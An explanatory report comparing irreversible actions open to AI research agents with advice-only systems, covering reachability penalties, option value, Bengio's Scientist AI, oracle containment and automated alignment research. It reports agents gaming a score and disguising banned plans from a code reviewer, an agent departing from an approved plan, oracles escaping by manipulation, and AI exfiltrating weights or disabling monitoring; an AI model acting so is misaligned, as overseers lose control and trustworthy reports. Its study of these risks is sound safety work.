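# Irreversible actions open to AI research agents but not to advice-only systems

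## What makes an action irreversible, and what each kind of system can do

An AI research agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out research steps itself. It writes and runs code, calls other software, and may keep going for hours or days. An advice-only system returns an answer, a forecast or a proposal, and nothing else changes until a person acts on it. Engineers can build both from the same model, but the two differ in their affordances, meaning the things a system can do in its environment, such as writing a file, starting a job on a computing cluster or reaching the internet.

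Both kinds of system make mistakes, most of which people can correct. The worry about agents is that they can directly take steps that nobody can undo. Opinions differ widely on how much this should count against them. Some researchers want powerful AI to answer questions and leave all action to people, as in the Scientist AI proposal. Others hold that agents can do useful research within well-chosen limits. Others point out that an advice-only system can also cause lasting harm, because people follow its advice.

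A model's weights are the numbers that make it up, and anyone with a copy of them can run or retrain the model. A training run is the computation that sets the weights, in which a program adjusts them repeatedly as the model processes examples. Fine-tuning is a further, usually shorter, training run on a finished model. Compute means the chips and machine time needed to train or run a model. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's effects inside it, typically by limiting internet access and file permissions (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). An approval step is a point at which an action waits until a person, or a reviewing system acting for one, allows it. The definition of an AI agent in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes the words "with little to no human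 oversight", so operators have to add approval steps and any other oversight.

### One experiment, two set-ups

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a new training method makes a model less deceptive, meaning less likely to give people false beliefs to achieve a goal.

The advice-only system receives the question and returns a plan to fine-tune one copy of an existing model with the new method and another with the old one, test both in a few hundred situations where a lie would earn a better score, and count the lies. The lead researcher reads the plan and can reject it. A programmer writes the training code, or reviews code that the system drafted, and can refuse to run any line that looks wrong. The cluster manager decides whether to grant the compute. An engineer starts the run, watches the error figures and can stop it. When the counts come in, the team can question them and ask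 for a repeat. Finally, someone decides whether to publish and whether to use the method on a model for customers. People can therefore stop the work at six points. More importantly, nothing happens unless someone acts on the plan.

With a research agent, a person writes the task, sets the permissions and the budget, and can decline to start. The agent then works alone until it reports. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) describes a test environment that shows a common arrangement. The agent gets a code repository, a written research goal and a grading script that it can run itself. It works inside an isolated container on a single graphics chip for up to 24 hours, with a budget of $10 to $20. It forms a hypothesis, edits the code, trains, grades the result and tries again. The environment records its commands and code edits, and a second AI program later checks the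 records for signs of cheating, such as altered grading code. In the deception experiment, the next sure chance for a person to say no comes when the report arrives. By then the agent has rewritten the code many times, used the compute and trained the models. A person can step in sooner only if the operators built an approval step or someone happens to be reading the log.

Approving an agent's plan at the start of a run doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a human reviewer discussed an agent's training strategy with it until the reviewer was satisfied, and the run then proceeded without human involvement. In one case the agent inspected the model, found that the model could already produce the required output format, and skipped the warm-up training it had proposed. This was probably sensible, but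 the reviewer had approved a plan that included the warm-up, and the set-up didn't require the agent to ask before changing it.

The six chances to refuse advice also separate the two kinds of system less clearly than they seem to, because they matter only if people are prepared to use them. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, quantifies this as the share of a person's behavior that follows the advice. At zero the system has no effect on the world, and at one it is in effect an agent that acts through the person. A laboratory whose staff run whatever the system suggests is close to one, despite having six approval steps on paper.

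### Reachable, at what cost, by when

An action is irreversible when the people responsible have no acceptable way to undo its effects by the time they notice it. There may never have been a way to restore the earlier state, restoring it may take too much money or effort or do too much harm, or the chance to restore it may have passed.

The most careful treatment of the way back comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted agents to do their task without needless damage: to cross a room, say, without breaking the vase that stands on the shortest path. They define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

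R(x; y) = max E[γ^N]

where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and the maximum runs over everything the agent could do. With γ at 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of about 0.73, and one that nobody can get back to has a reachability of 0. So the measure already contains a rough notion of cost, in that a longer way back gives a lower score.

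A penalty based only on whether the starting state can still be reached does not distinguish between greater and lesser irreversible damage. If a laboratory has two unique datasets, A and B, and no backups, deleting A makes the starting state permanently unreachable, so its unreachability (one minus R) rises to the maximum of 1. Deleting B as well leaves it at 1, so the penalty gives an agent no reason to spare B once A is gone. Krakovna and colleagues saw the same failure in a toy grid world where the agent had to push a box out of its way. Every possible push counted as equally irreversible, so the penalty gave the agent no reason to avoid the short route that jams the box in a corner.

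Their remedy, relative reachability, looks at all the states that an action puts out of reach:

d(s; s′) = (1/n) × Σ max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0)

Here, s is the state after the action, s′ is the baseline for comparison, and the sum runs over all n possible states z. In the dataset example, with γ set to 1 so that only reachability counts, deleting A cuts off two of the four states and scores 0.5. Deleting both cuts off three and scores 0.75. If a backup of A exists, deleting A scores 0.

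The choice of baseline also matters. An agent penalized for every departure from the starting state has a reason to block other people's irreversible acts too. In one test environment, such an agent takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer can eat it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each step with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step. They also weigh the penalty against the task's reward instead of forbidding irreversible acts outright, because some tasks require them. Research includes such tasks, since publishing a paper is irreversible.

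The formula measures what the agent could restore, but oversight depends on what the people responsible could restore. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives a practical test that also applies to them. Exact restoration has three requirements: a full record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider who has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of what an agent did may meet only the first requirement.

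Many actions fall between fully reversible and irreversible. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort agent actions into those that change nothing (reading a file), those with an exact inverse (creating a file that one can delete), those that people can only compensate for (sending a mistaken email and then a correction, or canceling a ticket for a fee) and those with no practical remedy (a settled payment, unique data deleted without a backup). They argue that a more capable agent cannot make a step easier to undo once it has taken it, and that only different tools or leaving irreversible steps until the end can help. Agent builders have done little about this so far. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and rollback of effects outside the system was even rarer.

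The formulas leave out the deadline for undoing an action. If an agent deletes a dataset on Monday and the storage system overwrites the last backup two weeks later, people can still restore the data on Tuesday with some inconvenience. Three weeks later the loss is permanent, even though the agent has done nothing further. Whether a mistake becomes permanent therefore depends on whether people notice it while they can still undo it. Agents make timely recovery harder because they can take hundreds of further steps that build on a mistake before anyone reads the log.

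### What an open choice is worth

In the 1970s, economists studying land use explained why it can be worth giving something up to keep a choice open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, criticized much environmental work for treating uncertain quantities as if they were certain. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the simplest form of their model. An owner can develop a tract of land now or later, and next period the owner will learn what the land is worth if left wild. Development is permanent, so developing now removes next period's choice, while waiting lets the owner choose with better knowledge. The value that this knowledge adds is called the quasi-option value. According to an OECD explanation, it depends on irreversibility, uncertainty, and an opportunity to learn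 more.

The same arithmetic applies if the laboratory considers posting the weights of its newly trained model for anyone to download. Suppose public access is worth 10 units this year. Its value after that depends on whether the model has a dangerous flaw, which nobody will know until after a year of testing. There is a 0.7 probability that the model is harmless and later access is worth 50, and a 0.3 probability that it has the flaw and later access is worth −100.

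- Post now: 10 + (0.7 × 50) − (0.3 × 100) = 15.
- Wait, test, and post only if the model is harmless: 0.7 × 50 = 35.
- Wait without testing, then post on the average: (0.7 × 50) − (0.3 × 100) = 5.

The quasi-option value is 35 − 5 = 30, so with the tests coming, the first-year benefit would have to exceed 30, rather than zero, to justify posting at once. The net gain from waiting is smaller, 35 − 15 = 20, because the laboratory forgoes the first year's benefit of 10. Fisher treated these two notions of option value as equivalent. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the quasi-option value, which is the value of learning given that one waits, from the net value of waiting.

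If the laboratory could recall the weights, it would post them at once, withdraw them if the tests found a flaw, and collect 10 + 35 = 45. It has a reason to wait only because it can't recall them.

In the simple model, knowledge arrives with time, but in a laboratory it often arrives only when someone runs an experiment. In the example, a year of waiting without tests is worth 5, against 15 for going ahead. Option value is therefore a poor argument against experiments as such, but it favors running reversible experiments before irreversible ones.

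### Research actions and their undo

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable (a further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known cost), hard to recover, and irreversible. They labeled 536 software tools that agents can call. Of these, 333 change nothing, and 115 of the remaining 203 are labeled irreversible. The labels are drafts and open to dispute. When one of the two researchers reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were stricter. The table below applies their criteria to research work. It gives conditions rather than numbers of days because each laboratory sets its own retention periods for backups.

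| Action | How people undo it | How long that stays possible | What stays behind | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit code | Go back to the saved earlier version | While the history exists; harder once others have built on the edit | Results that the faulty code produced | Restorable |
| Delete data | Copy it back from a backup | Until the backup expires | Gaps in any work done meanwhile | Restorable with a backup, irreversible without |
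| Spend compute | Stop the job and save the remainder | Until the job ends | The bill, and the lost machine time | Compensable in money; the time is gone |
| Change a training set | Restore the old version | Simple until a run uses the new one; after that, people must also retrain | Models that learned from the altered data | Restorable, later compensable |
| Train a model | Delete the new weights and return to the old ones | While every copy is in the laboratory's hands | Spent compute, and anything the model has already produced | Restorable, apart from the compute |
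| Publish a result | Issue a correction or retraction | At any time, but it never reaches every reader | Copies, and work that builds on the result | Irreversible |
| Send weights out | Take down the source; ask recipients to delete | Fully, only before the first copy leaves | Every copy, and every model made from one | Irreversible |
| Enter another organization's system | Close the access; the owner changes passwords and rebuilds machines | Depends on the owner, and on when the owner finds out | Whatever the agent read or copied; the owner's costs | Hard to recover; irreversible for data taken |

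Whether an action can be reversed depends heavily on the circumstances. Training a model is among the most consequential actions on the list, but a laboratory can delete the model as long as it holds every copy. Deleting a file may be easy to undo or permanent, depending on a backup setting that the agent may never have checked.

Even for actions in the top row, an undo button is weak evidence that an action is reversible, and it becomes weaker the longer other people keep working. Waghmare and Sufi tested several undo procedures on small files and databases. When a colleague had edited a file after the agent did, restoring the saved original erased the colleague's work in all eight trials. A more careful method, which merges the versions, kept that work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but left the file unchanged when they were on the same line. In Git, a common program for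 tracking versions of code, running an undo command after a colleague had added later work removed the colleague's entry from the history and left the agent's in place.

None of these actions is open to an advice-only system by itself. A person who follows its advice can take every one of them.

### Why copies are the hardest case

Publication, the transfer of weights to outsiders, and intrusion all leave information in somebody else's possession. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so it can go unnoticed for much longer than the theft of a machine. To reverse the copying, people would have to find every copy, have the power to delete each one, and know that they had found them all. The last condition is close to impossible to establish, because a stranger could keep a copy on a disk in a drawer without anyone else knowing. For this reason Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery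 of content to outsiders as irreversible, even where the sender can delete the message afterwards. A backup does not help, because the laboratory still has the file but has lost exclusive possession of it.

How fully a transfer of model weights can be reversed depends on where the copies are. A laboratory can search its own storage for a stray copy, and if the weights went to one known recipient, a contract or a court may force their deletion. Public release is the hardest to reverse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but anyone determined can still find a copy that others have stored or posted elsewhere. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also push a repair to every user at once, but it cannot do this for copies on other people's machines. The safeguards inside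 the weights do not last long either. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older model from Meta, with less than $200 of compute.

A research agent that can read model weights and reach the internet may be able to send the weights out with a single command that looks much like the ordinary file transfers around it. An advice-only system needs a person to upload them. But its answers can also spread dangerous information, and deleting the chat doesn't make a person forget what they read.

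## The case for AI that answers but does not act

A laboratory can try to block every way an AI agent could send out model weights. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, would prefer that laboratories build AI with no goal that sending out the weights could serve. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called the Scientist AI. It would explain observations and estimate how likely statements are to be true, and people would decide how to act on its answers. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, is developing the design.

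Bengio worries more about AI that intends harm than about AI that makes mistakes. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), he said that a small mistake by an AI might kill somebody, but that getting rid of humanity would take many coordinated actions over a long time, and therefore an intention. He also thought it unlikely that anyone would halt the growth of AI's capabilities, which leaves its intentions to work on. According to Bengio and colleagues, current training can produce unwanted goals in two ways. Models learn to continue text written by people, who have goals such as staying alive. Developers then use reinforcement learning to reward models for results, and a system can achieve more if it stays on.

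### Intelligence, affordances and goals

Bengio and colleagues hold that dangerous agency requires intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness together, and that each comes in degrees. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the means to act on the world. Their example is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be brilliant but has no such means. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. A program that learns to label pictures of cats and dogs as accurately as possible has no such preference, but it acquires one if its developers artificially give cats double weight.

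In 2025 they claimed that removing any one ingredient would prevent most kinds of loss of control. *The Scientist AI*, a LawZero white paper by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, claims only that doing so would substantially reduce the risks. The weaker claim is easier to defend because affordances are hard to reduce to zero. Even a sandboxed system can affect the world through the people who read its output.

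The Scientist AI should therefore be highly intelligent, with no goals and few affordances. Both restrictions make irreversible actions less likely. A system without affordances can't delete or send anything. A system with affordances but no goals could still delete or send something by accident, but it would have no reason to try again after a refusal or to hide what it had done.

### Earlier oracles

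Researchers call an AI that only answers questions an oracle. LessWrong, a discussion site about AI and reasoning, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom on its *Oracle AI* page. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but "still remains potentially dangerous". Part of the danger was that it could exploit its readers' psychological weaknesses to get them to act for it.

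*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) draws on that paper to list ways an oracle might escape its confinement, including blackmail, bribery, feigned kindness and answers that subtly change the world until somebody releases it. It also mentions informal games in which one person played the oracle and another its supervisor, and the oracle players talked their way out surprisingly often. Games between people are weak evidence about AI, but they suggest that a supervisor's resolve is an unreliable safeguard.

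Among the proposed remedies, *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) lists restricting the oracle to "yes" or "no" answers and resetting it after every question so that it cannot manipulate a user over time. These measures are meant to contain an oracle that may have a goal, whereas Bengio and colleagues want to train a system that never acquires one. They accept the point from 2012 that answers affect the world through the people who use them, and add that even a goal as innocent as long-term accuracy could be dangerous, since one way to make better predictions is to make the world more predictable.

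### One correct number

The Scientist AI has two parts. A world model proposes theories, made of statements about causes and effects, that could explain the data. An inference machine takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and returns the probability that Y is true given X. Both rely on Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. If T is a theory, D is the data and L(T) is the number of bits it takes to write the theory down, then

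P(T | D) ∝ 2^(−L(T)) × P(D | T)

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D)

A theory gets more weight the shorter it is and the more probable it makes the observed data. The answer to a question is the weighted average of all the theories' predictions.

Suppose the laboratory from the deception experiment asks whether its new training method will make the model lie less to customers. Theory A is that the method makes the model more honest in general. Theory B is that the method makes the model honest only when it recognizes a test. Both fit the test results so far equally well, but B takes one more bit to write down, so A gets a weight of 2/3 and B gets 1/3. If the chance of fewer lies is 0.9 under A and 0.3 under B, the answer is (2/3 × 0.9) + (1/3 × 0.3) = 0.7.

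A system with a stake in the method's adoption might gain by answering 0.95. The inference machine does not have this freedom, because its training counts any answer other than 0.7 as an error. An ordinary chatbot can choose among many acceptable replies, so a hidden goal could influence its choice.

This is strictly true only of a perfectly trained machine. Nobody can add up all possible theories, so a neural network has to approximate the sum, and its answers will contain errors. Bengio and colleagues expect these errors to shrink as developers use more compute for training, but expect agents to become more dangerous with more compute. When they wrote, however, researchers had tried these approximation methods only on short theories within single domains.

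Some questions also lack a single correct answer. If a question assumes something impossible, its probability becomes zero divided by zero, and any number is a valid answer. Bengio and colleagues propose that the system refuse such questions. Forecasts that influence their own truth are harder. Suppose the laboratory will drop the new method if the forecast is below 0.5. A forecast of 0.7 is then correct, because the laboratory goes ahead and the method works with probability 0.7. A forecast of 0 is also correct, because the laboratory drops the method and it never reaches a customer. A system that could pick either number would in effect be making the laboratory's decision. One remedy is to ask about a hypothetical world in which the forecast has no influence, for instance because the software deletes it at once. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, getting accurate answers to hypothetical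 questions about the system's own output is still an open problem.

### Training that ignores results

Human writing is full of lies, boasts and sales talk, and a model that learns to imitate it may also pick up the motives behind it. LawZero therefore wants to label the data before training. A web page stating that the Earth is flat would be entered as a record that a certain author wrote this on a certain date, which is true. The system would have to judge separately, from all the evidence, whether the Earth is flat, and even a million such pages would be stronger evidence about their authors than about the Earth.

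Reinforcement learning can teach a model to manipulate people if that earns a reward, so LawZero also excludes from the Scientist AI's training any signal that depends on the effects of its answers. LawZero calls this consequence invariance. The system can still predict consequences, including those of its own answers, and a future version can train on later events as facts to explain. But nobody selects a version because its answers had welcome effects.

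Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop this into a mathematical argument. They group all possible predictors by how well they score in training, and show that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Here, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training starts, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The harms include a system copying its own weights to an outside server or persuading its operators to turn off monitoring. The researchers expect R to be tiny because such harms would require many errors that all point the same way. In one example, a predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and the harm occurs only if it misjudges 100 replies to each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent,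 the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. Consequence invariance should keep C small, since training then has no signal favoring dangerous predictors.

The inequality is simple algebra, so the argument depends on the assumptions about C and R, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly in practice. The tiny number in the illustration also depends on errors being independent, though the theorem does not, and errors in a neural network often share a cause. The researchers propose searching the groups for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but the search could not prove that claim. The researchers also give requirements for labeling the data but no finished method, so the argument is about a design that nobody has tested as a working system.

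### A wrong answer stays a sentence

The benefit for reversibility doesn't depend on the theorem. If the Scientist AI wrongly reports a 0.98 probability that a folder of old model weights is a duplicate, the folder is still there, and an engineer can look for the other copy, ask for the reasoning behind the number, or ignore the report. The error does lasting damage only if somebody deletes the folder because of it, though people who trust the system may well do that. An agent that makes the same error may itself delete the folder a second later.

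Giving no answer is also usually safe. The 2026 design includes a guardrail that checks each output before release. It uses the predictor to estimate how much an answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. For example, an answer that raised the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1% would multiply the odds by about ten. If the increase reaches a set limit, the system withholds the answer.

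Bengio and colleagues point out that this check assumes doing nothing is the cautious choice. For a system that answers questions it nearly always is, because the person asking can wait or look elsewhere. But an agent that stops halfway through moving a dataset may leave both copies incomplete, so its builders need to decide in advance what it should do when the guardrail blocks a step. The check also evaluates answers one at a time, so many answers could each pass but together cause a harm that none would cause alone. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of an overall risk budget to future work.

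### Who runs the experiments

Bengio and colleagues want scientists to use the Scientist AI as a research tool. In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio also proposes using it to monitor the agents that companies build anyway and reject dangerous inputs and outputs.

The Scientist AI suggests experiments but does not perform them. It favors experiments with a high information gain, which is the amount by which the result should reduce uncertainty about the theories. In the example above, repeating the old tests gains nothing, because A and B predict the same results. A test that the model can't distinguish from ordinary use, and for which A and B predict opposite results with certainty, gains 0.92 bits. This is all the uncertainty between two theories with weights of 2/3 and 1/3. In the 2025 proposal, humans then perform or simulate the experiment and add the results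 to the data. The system has no goal of settling the question itself, and if nobody runs the test, it keeps averaging over A and B.

The proposal includes a guardrail against dangerous or unethical experiments, but information gain doesn't measure whether people can undo an experiment. Releasing the model to the public might be the most informative test of how it treats customers, so the people in charge would still have to put reversible experiments first.

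The most ambitious use is research on superintelligence, AI that surpasses human intelligence. Scientists would use the Scientist AI to help find out whether anyone can build a superintelligent agent that is assuredly safe, and if so, how. Bengio and colleagues consider an untrusted agent unsuitable for this work because it might propose code with a back door that the scientists fail to notice. In the 2025 talk, Bengio called plans to speed up AI research with the most advanced AIs "crazy dangerous", partly for this reason. Such a back door could be very hard to reverse, because the new model might have helped to build its own successors before anyone found it.

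Bengio and colleagues do not rule out agents permanently. They think humanity may need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself against a rogue one, and they suggest that turning a Scientist AI into an agent with guardrails would be a good starting point for safer agents. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as a current research direction.

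In AI research, the human part of an experiment can also become very small. A chemist has to handle materials, but an AI experiment is often a program that somebody starts with one command, and a few lines of code could replace that person.

### When software carries out the answers

Critics object that those few lines would turn the predictor into an agent. Connecting a program that rates chess moves to software that plays the top-rated move produces a chess player, although the program itself has not changed. The same can happen in a laboratory. The software lists ten commands and queries the Scientist AI for the probability that each will get a training run finished by Friday. It runs the command with the highest probability, adds the result to the next query and repeats. Even if every answer is honest and the predictor keeps no memory between queries, the system as a whole pursues a goal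 and tracks its progress.

If the software runs the top-rated command, and that command frees disk space by deleting the only copy of a dataset, the data can't be recovered. The predictor could have given that loss a high probability, but the software requested only the probability of finishing by Friday. On this view, safety depends much more on how the model is connected to other software than on how it was trained.

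Bengio and colleagues describe nearly the same loop. They say a user could build it, deliberately or inadvertently, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve a goal and having other software do it. They also concede that asking for action plans could bring back the dangers of goal-seeking, even in a model trained without reward. They rely mostly on protections outside the model: guardrails, security measures and regulation. The 2026 mathematical argument does not cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents that people build on top of the predictor.

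Their main reply is that the model is unlikely to have hidden goals. They argue that training does not reward the predictor for the effects of its answers, that a well-posed question has one correct answer, and that the predictor keeps no memory between questions. A theory with a hidden agenda would also be longer, and ten extra bits reduce its initial weight by a factor of 1,024. If these arguments hold, the goal in the Friday example is in the software, where an auditor can read it and an engineer can change it.

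If the laboratory decides to do the opposite of whatever the system recommends, an agent that wants a particular outcome has a reason to change its answer, whereas a predictor doesn't, as long as the question is about something the laboratory's decision cannot affect. When engineers disconnect a predictor's tools, the loop stops and the predictor can still answer questions. But a model that acquired its own goals through reinforcement learning still has them after its tools are disconnected, and it may try to persuade the engineers to reconnect it.

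The critics are right, however, that an honest model does not make a system's actions reversible. The permissions that people give the surrounding software determine what the system can delete or send. The mathematical argument offers little help here, because it covers harms that require many coordinated errors, and LawZero says it does not cover one-off honest mistakes. A single mistake is enough to delete the only copy of a dataset or upload model weights to a public site.

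Removing goals therefore protects against a system that seeks out irreversible steps or conceals them. Preventing it from taking one by mistake requires limiting what it can do, which makes it somewhat slower and less useful. LawZero's 2026 design already relaxes that limit somewhat by letting separate, auditable code run searches and use other tools, subject to the guardrail. If LawZero or anyone else extends that code to running experiments, the result will be a research agent, and whether people can undo its mistakes will depend on backups and permissions, as with any other agent.

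## The case for research agents inside limits

If backups and permissions determine whether people can undo an agent's mistakes, a laboratory can set them up carefully and let the agent run experiments itself. Supporters of this approach argue that agents already do useful research faster than people can, and that a laboratory can arrange the work so that most mistakes waste only a little time and money.

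### Agents that repair other models

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 a task from alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. The agents had to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models, including deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs, and complying with disguised harmful requests.

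Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of the literature and the other agents' results, chose a method, and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any score. A second AI program read the code and rejected any method that used test questions or copied answers from a stronger model. If the code passed, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip, sent it to a separate evaluation program, and then tried again.

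The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If the original model answers honestly 40% of the time and the retrained one 70%, the method has closed half the gap to 100%. The evaluation program took the geometric mean of a method's scores on three to five tests, so a method that made no progress on one of them scored zero overall. It also disqualified methods that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

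For all ten problems, the top method beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and mostly persisted in simulated conversations designed to provoke the bad behavior.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method for one problem from a subset of seven. Chen and colleagues implemented their ideas and scored them the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction.

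The contest favored the agents. The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any scores, while the agents' best result was the highest of about 150, and taking the highest favors lucky measurements. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

But the unevenness also shows the benefit of an agent being able to test its own methods. Like the human researchers, an advice-only version of the same model would have proposed methods without learning how well they worked, unless somebody ran each one and reported the score. At 15 minutes of staff time each, 150 proposals would take 37.5 hours, about a working week for each problem. Chen and colleagues put model use at $4 an hour per agent, so running five agents for 48 hours cost about $960. They paid researchers $150 an hour, so the same money would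 cover less than seven hours of a researcher's time.

The main limit on these results is that all ten problems already had public tests. An agent has no measurable target if a problem is new or rare, or if people can't readily tell whether a solution works. The methods may also have damaged abilities that nobody measured, and nobody checked whether the gains would survive extensive further training.

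Some agents also cheated. A monitor that read the records afterwards flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to disguise a banned plan from the program that reviewed the code. Chen and colleagues reported no methods from the 39 attempts, but they warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

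In a more ambitious trial, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it raised the model's score on the ten problems to 65%. The version Anthropic released scored 72%. This trial is closer to the use laboratories care about, and a hidden flaw in its result would matter much more than one in a small test model.

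### A faster laboratory

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees to estimate how much AI speeds up research across the company. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The comparison period runs from March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the change (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

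The estimate is uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyzes the tests, and 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

Doubling a company's progress requires more than doubling the work its researchers get done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains why. Progress comes from better methods and from more training compute. If only the methods are improving faster, they must improve about two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods in turn takes both labor and compute for experiments. In a simple economic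 model that gives the two equal weight,

rate of new methods = √(labor × experiment compute)

If experiment compute grows as before, labor must increase four to nine times (the square of two to three). Cotra raises this to about ten times because ideas become harder to find, close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic staff informally reported. The result depends heavily on giving labor and compute equal weight. If labor had a weight of 0.7, a 2.5-fold gain in methods would require 3.7 times the labor instead of 6.25 times.

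In a July note, METR (2026) applied a similar model to coding agents alone. If Anthropic's researchers once spent half their time coding and now produce eight times as much code of equal quality, their total output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Lower-quality or wordier code would reduce the gain.

The November estimate covers all AI assistance, so it doesn't show how much speed Anthropic would lose if its models could only give advice. METR also found that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training by itself. People were still closely involved, and an advice-only system might have provided some of the gain.

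Bengio sees faster progress in AI capabilities as part of the danger, but it also strengthens the argument for using agents in safety research. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, because harder failures may appear only after an AI has worked for days, and studying them could take many long runs. That risk grows if companies use agents to make models more capable while safety researchers wait for people to run every test. Agents won't remove every delay, however. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the doubling shows that a shortage of compute for experiments isn't yet preventing large gains, but doesn't rule out that it will limit them later.

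### Can advice-only systems compete?

The writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that people will abandon advice-only systems, or "tool AIs", because agents are both more useful and more intelligent. The first half of the argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when only part of it speeds up. If people account for a share h of the time and AI makes the rest s times faster, then

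overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If people take up 20% of a research cycle and AI makes the rest ten times faster, the whole cycle runs about 3.6 times faster. Even an infinitely fast AI could not make it more than five times faster. The better the AI becomes, the more a laboratory gains by removing the person. Gwern adds that people who mostly approve an AI's choices lose the skill to correct them. In chess matches between teams that each combined people and computers, the people eventually lost games through their own mistakes, sometimes by clicking on the wrong move.

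The speed argument is decisive only if people take up a large share of the total time. They do when each training run takes 30 minutes, but an hour's review before a two-month run adds less than 0.1% to the schedule. The same is true of an hour's thought before a laboratory publishes weights that took months to produce. The argument is therefore strong for small, frequent experiments but weak for many of the steps that are hardest to undo. It also requires that competitors gain more from speed than they lose through accidents. Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to remain.

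The second half of the argument is that a system learns better if it can choose what to learn from. For example, a medical trial that stops as soon as the evidence is clear often needs only a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial needs. Gwern also offers a short proof that agents can always match tools. An agent can choose to only answer, so it can do as well as a tool where actions don't help, and better where they do.

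The proof assumes that the agent has enough experience to learn when it should not act. An agent that learns by trial may have to take a harmful, irreversible action before it learns to avoid such actions. The proof also compares the best performance each kind of system could reach, so it does not show that an agent able to hold back will do so.

Many of Gwern's examples of useful action happen inside the computation, such as choosing which part of an input to process or which examples to train on. A system can do these things without permission to delete files or use the internet. The Scientist AI already ranks experiments by how much they should reveal, but people run them. Gwern's point about learning is therefore a stronger argument for letting AI choose experiments than for giving it broad permissions.

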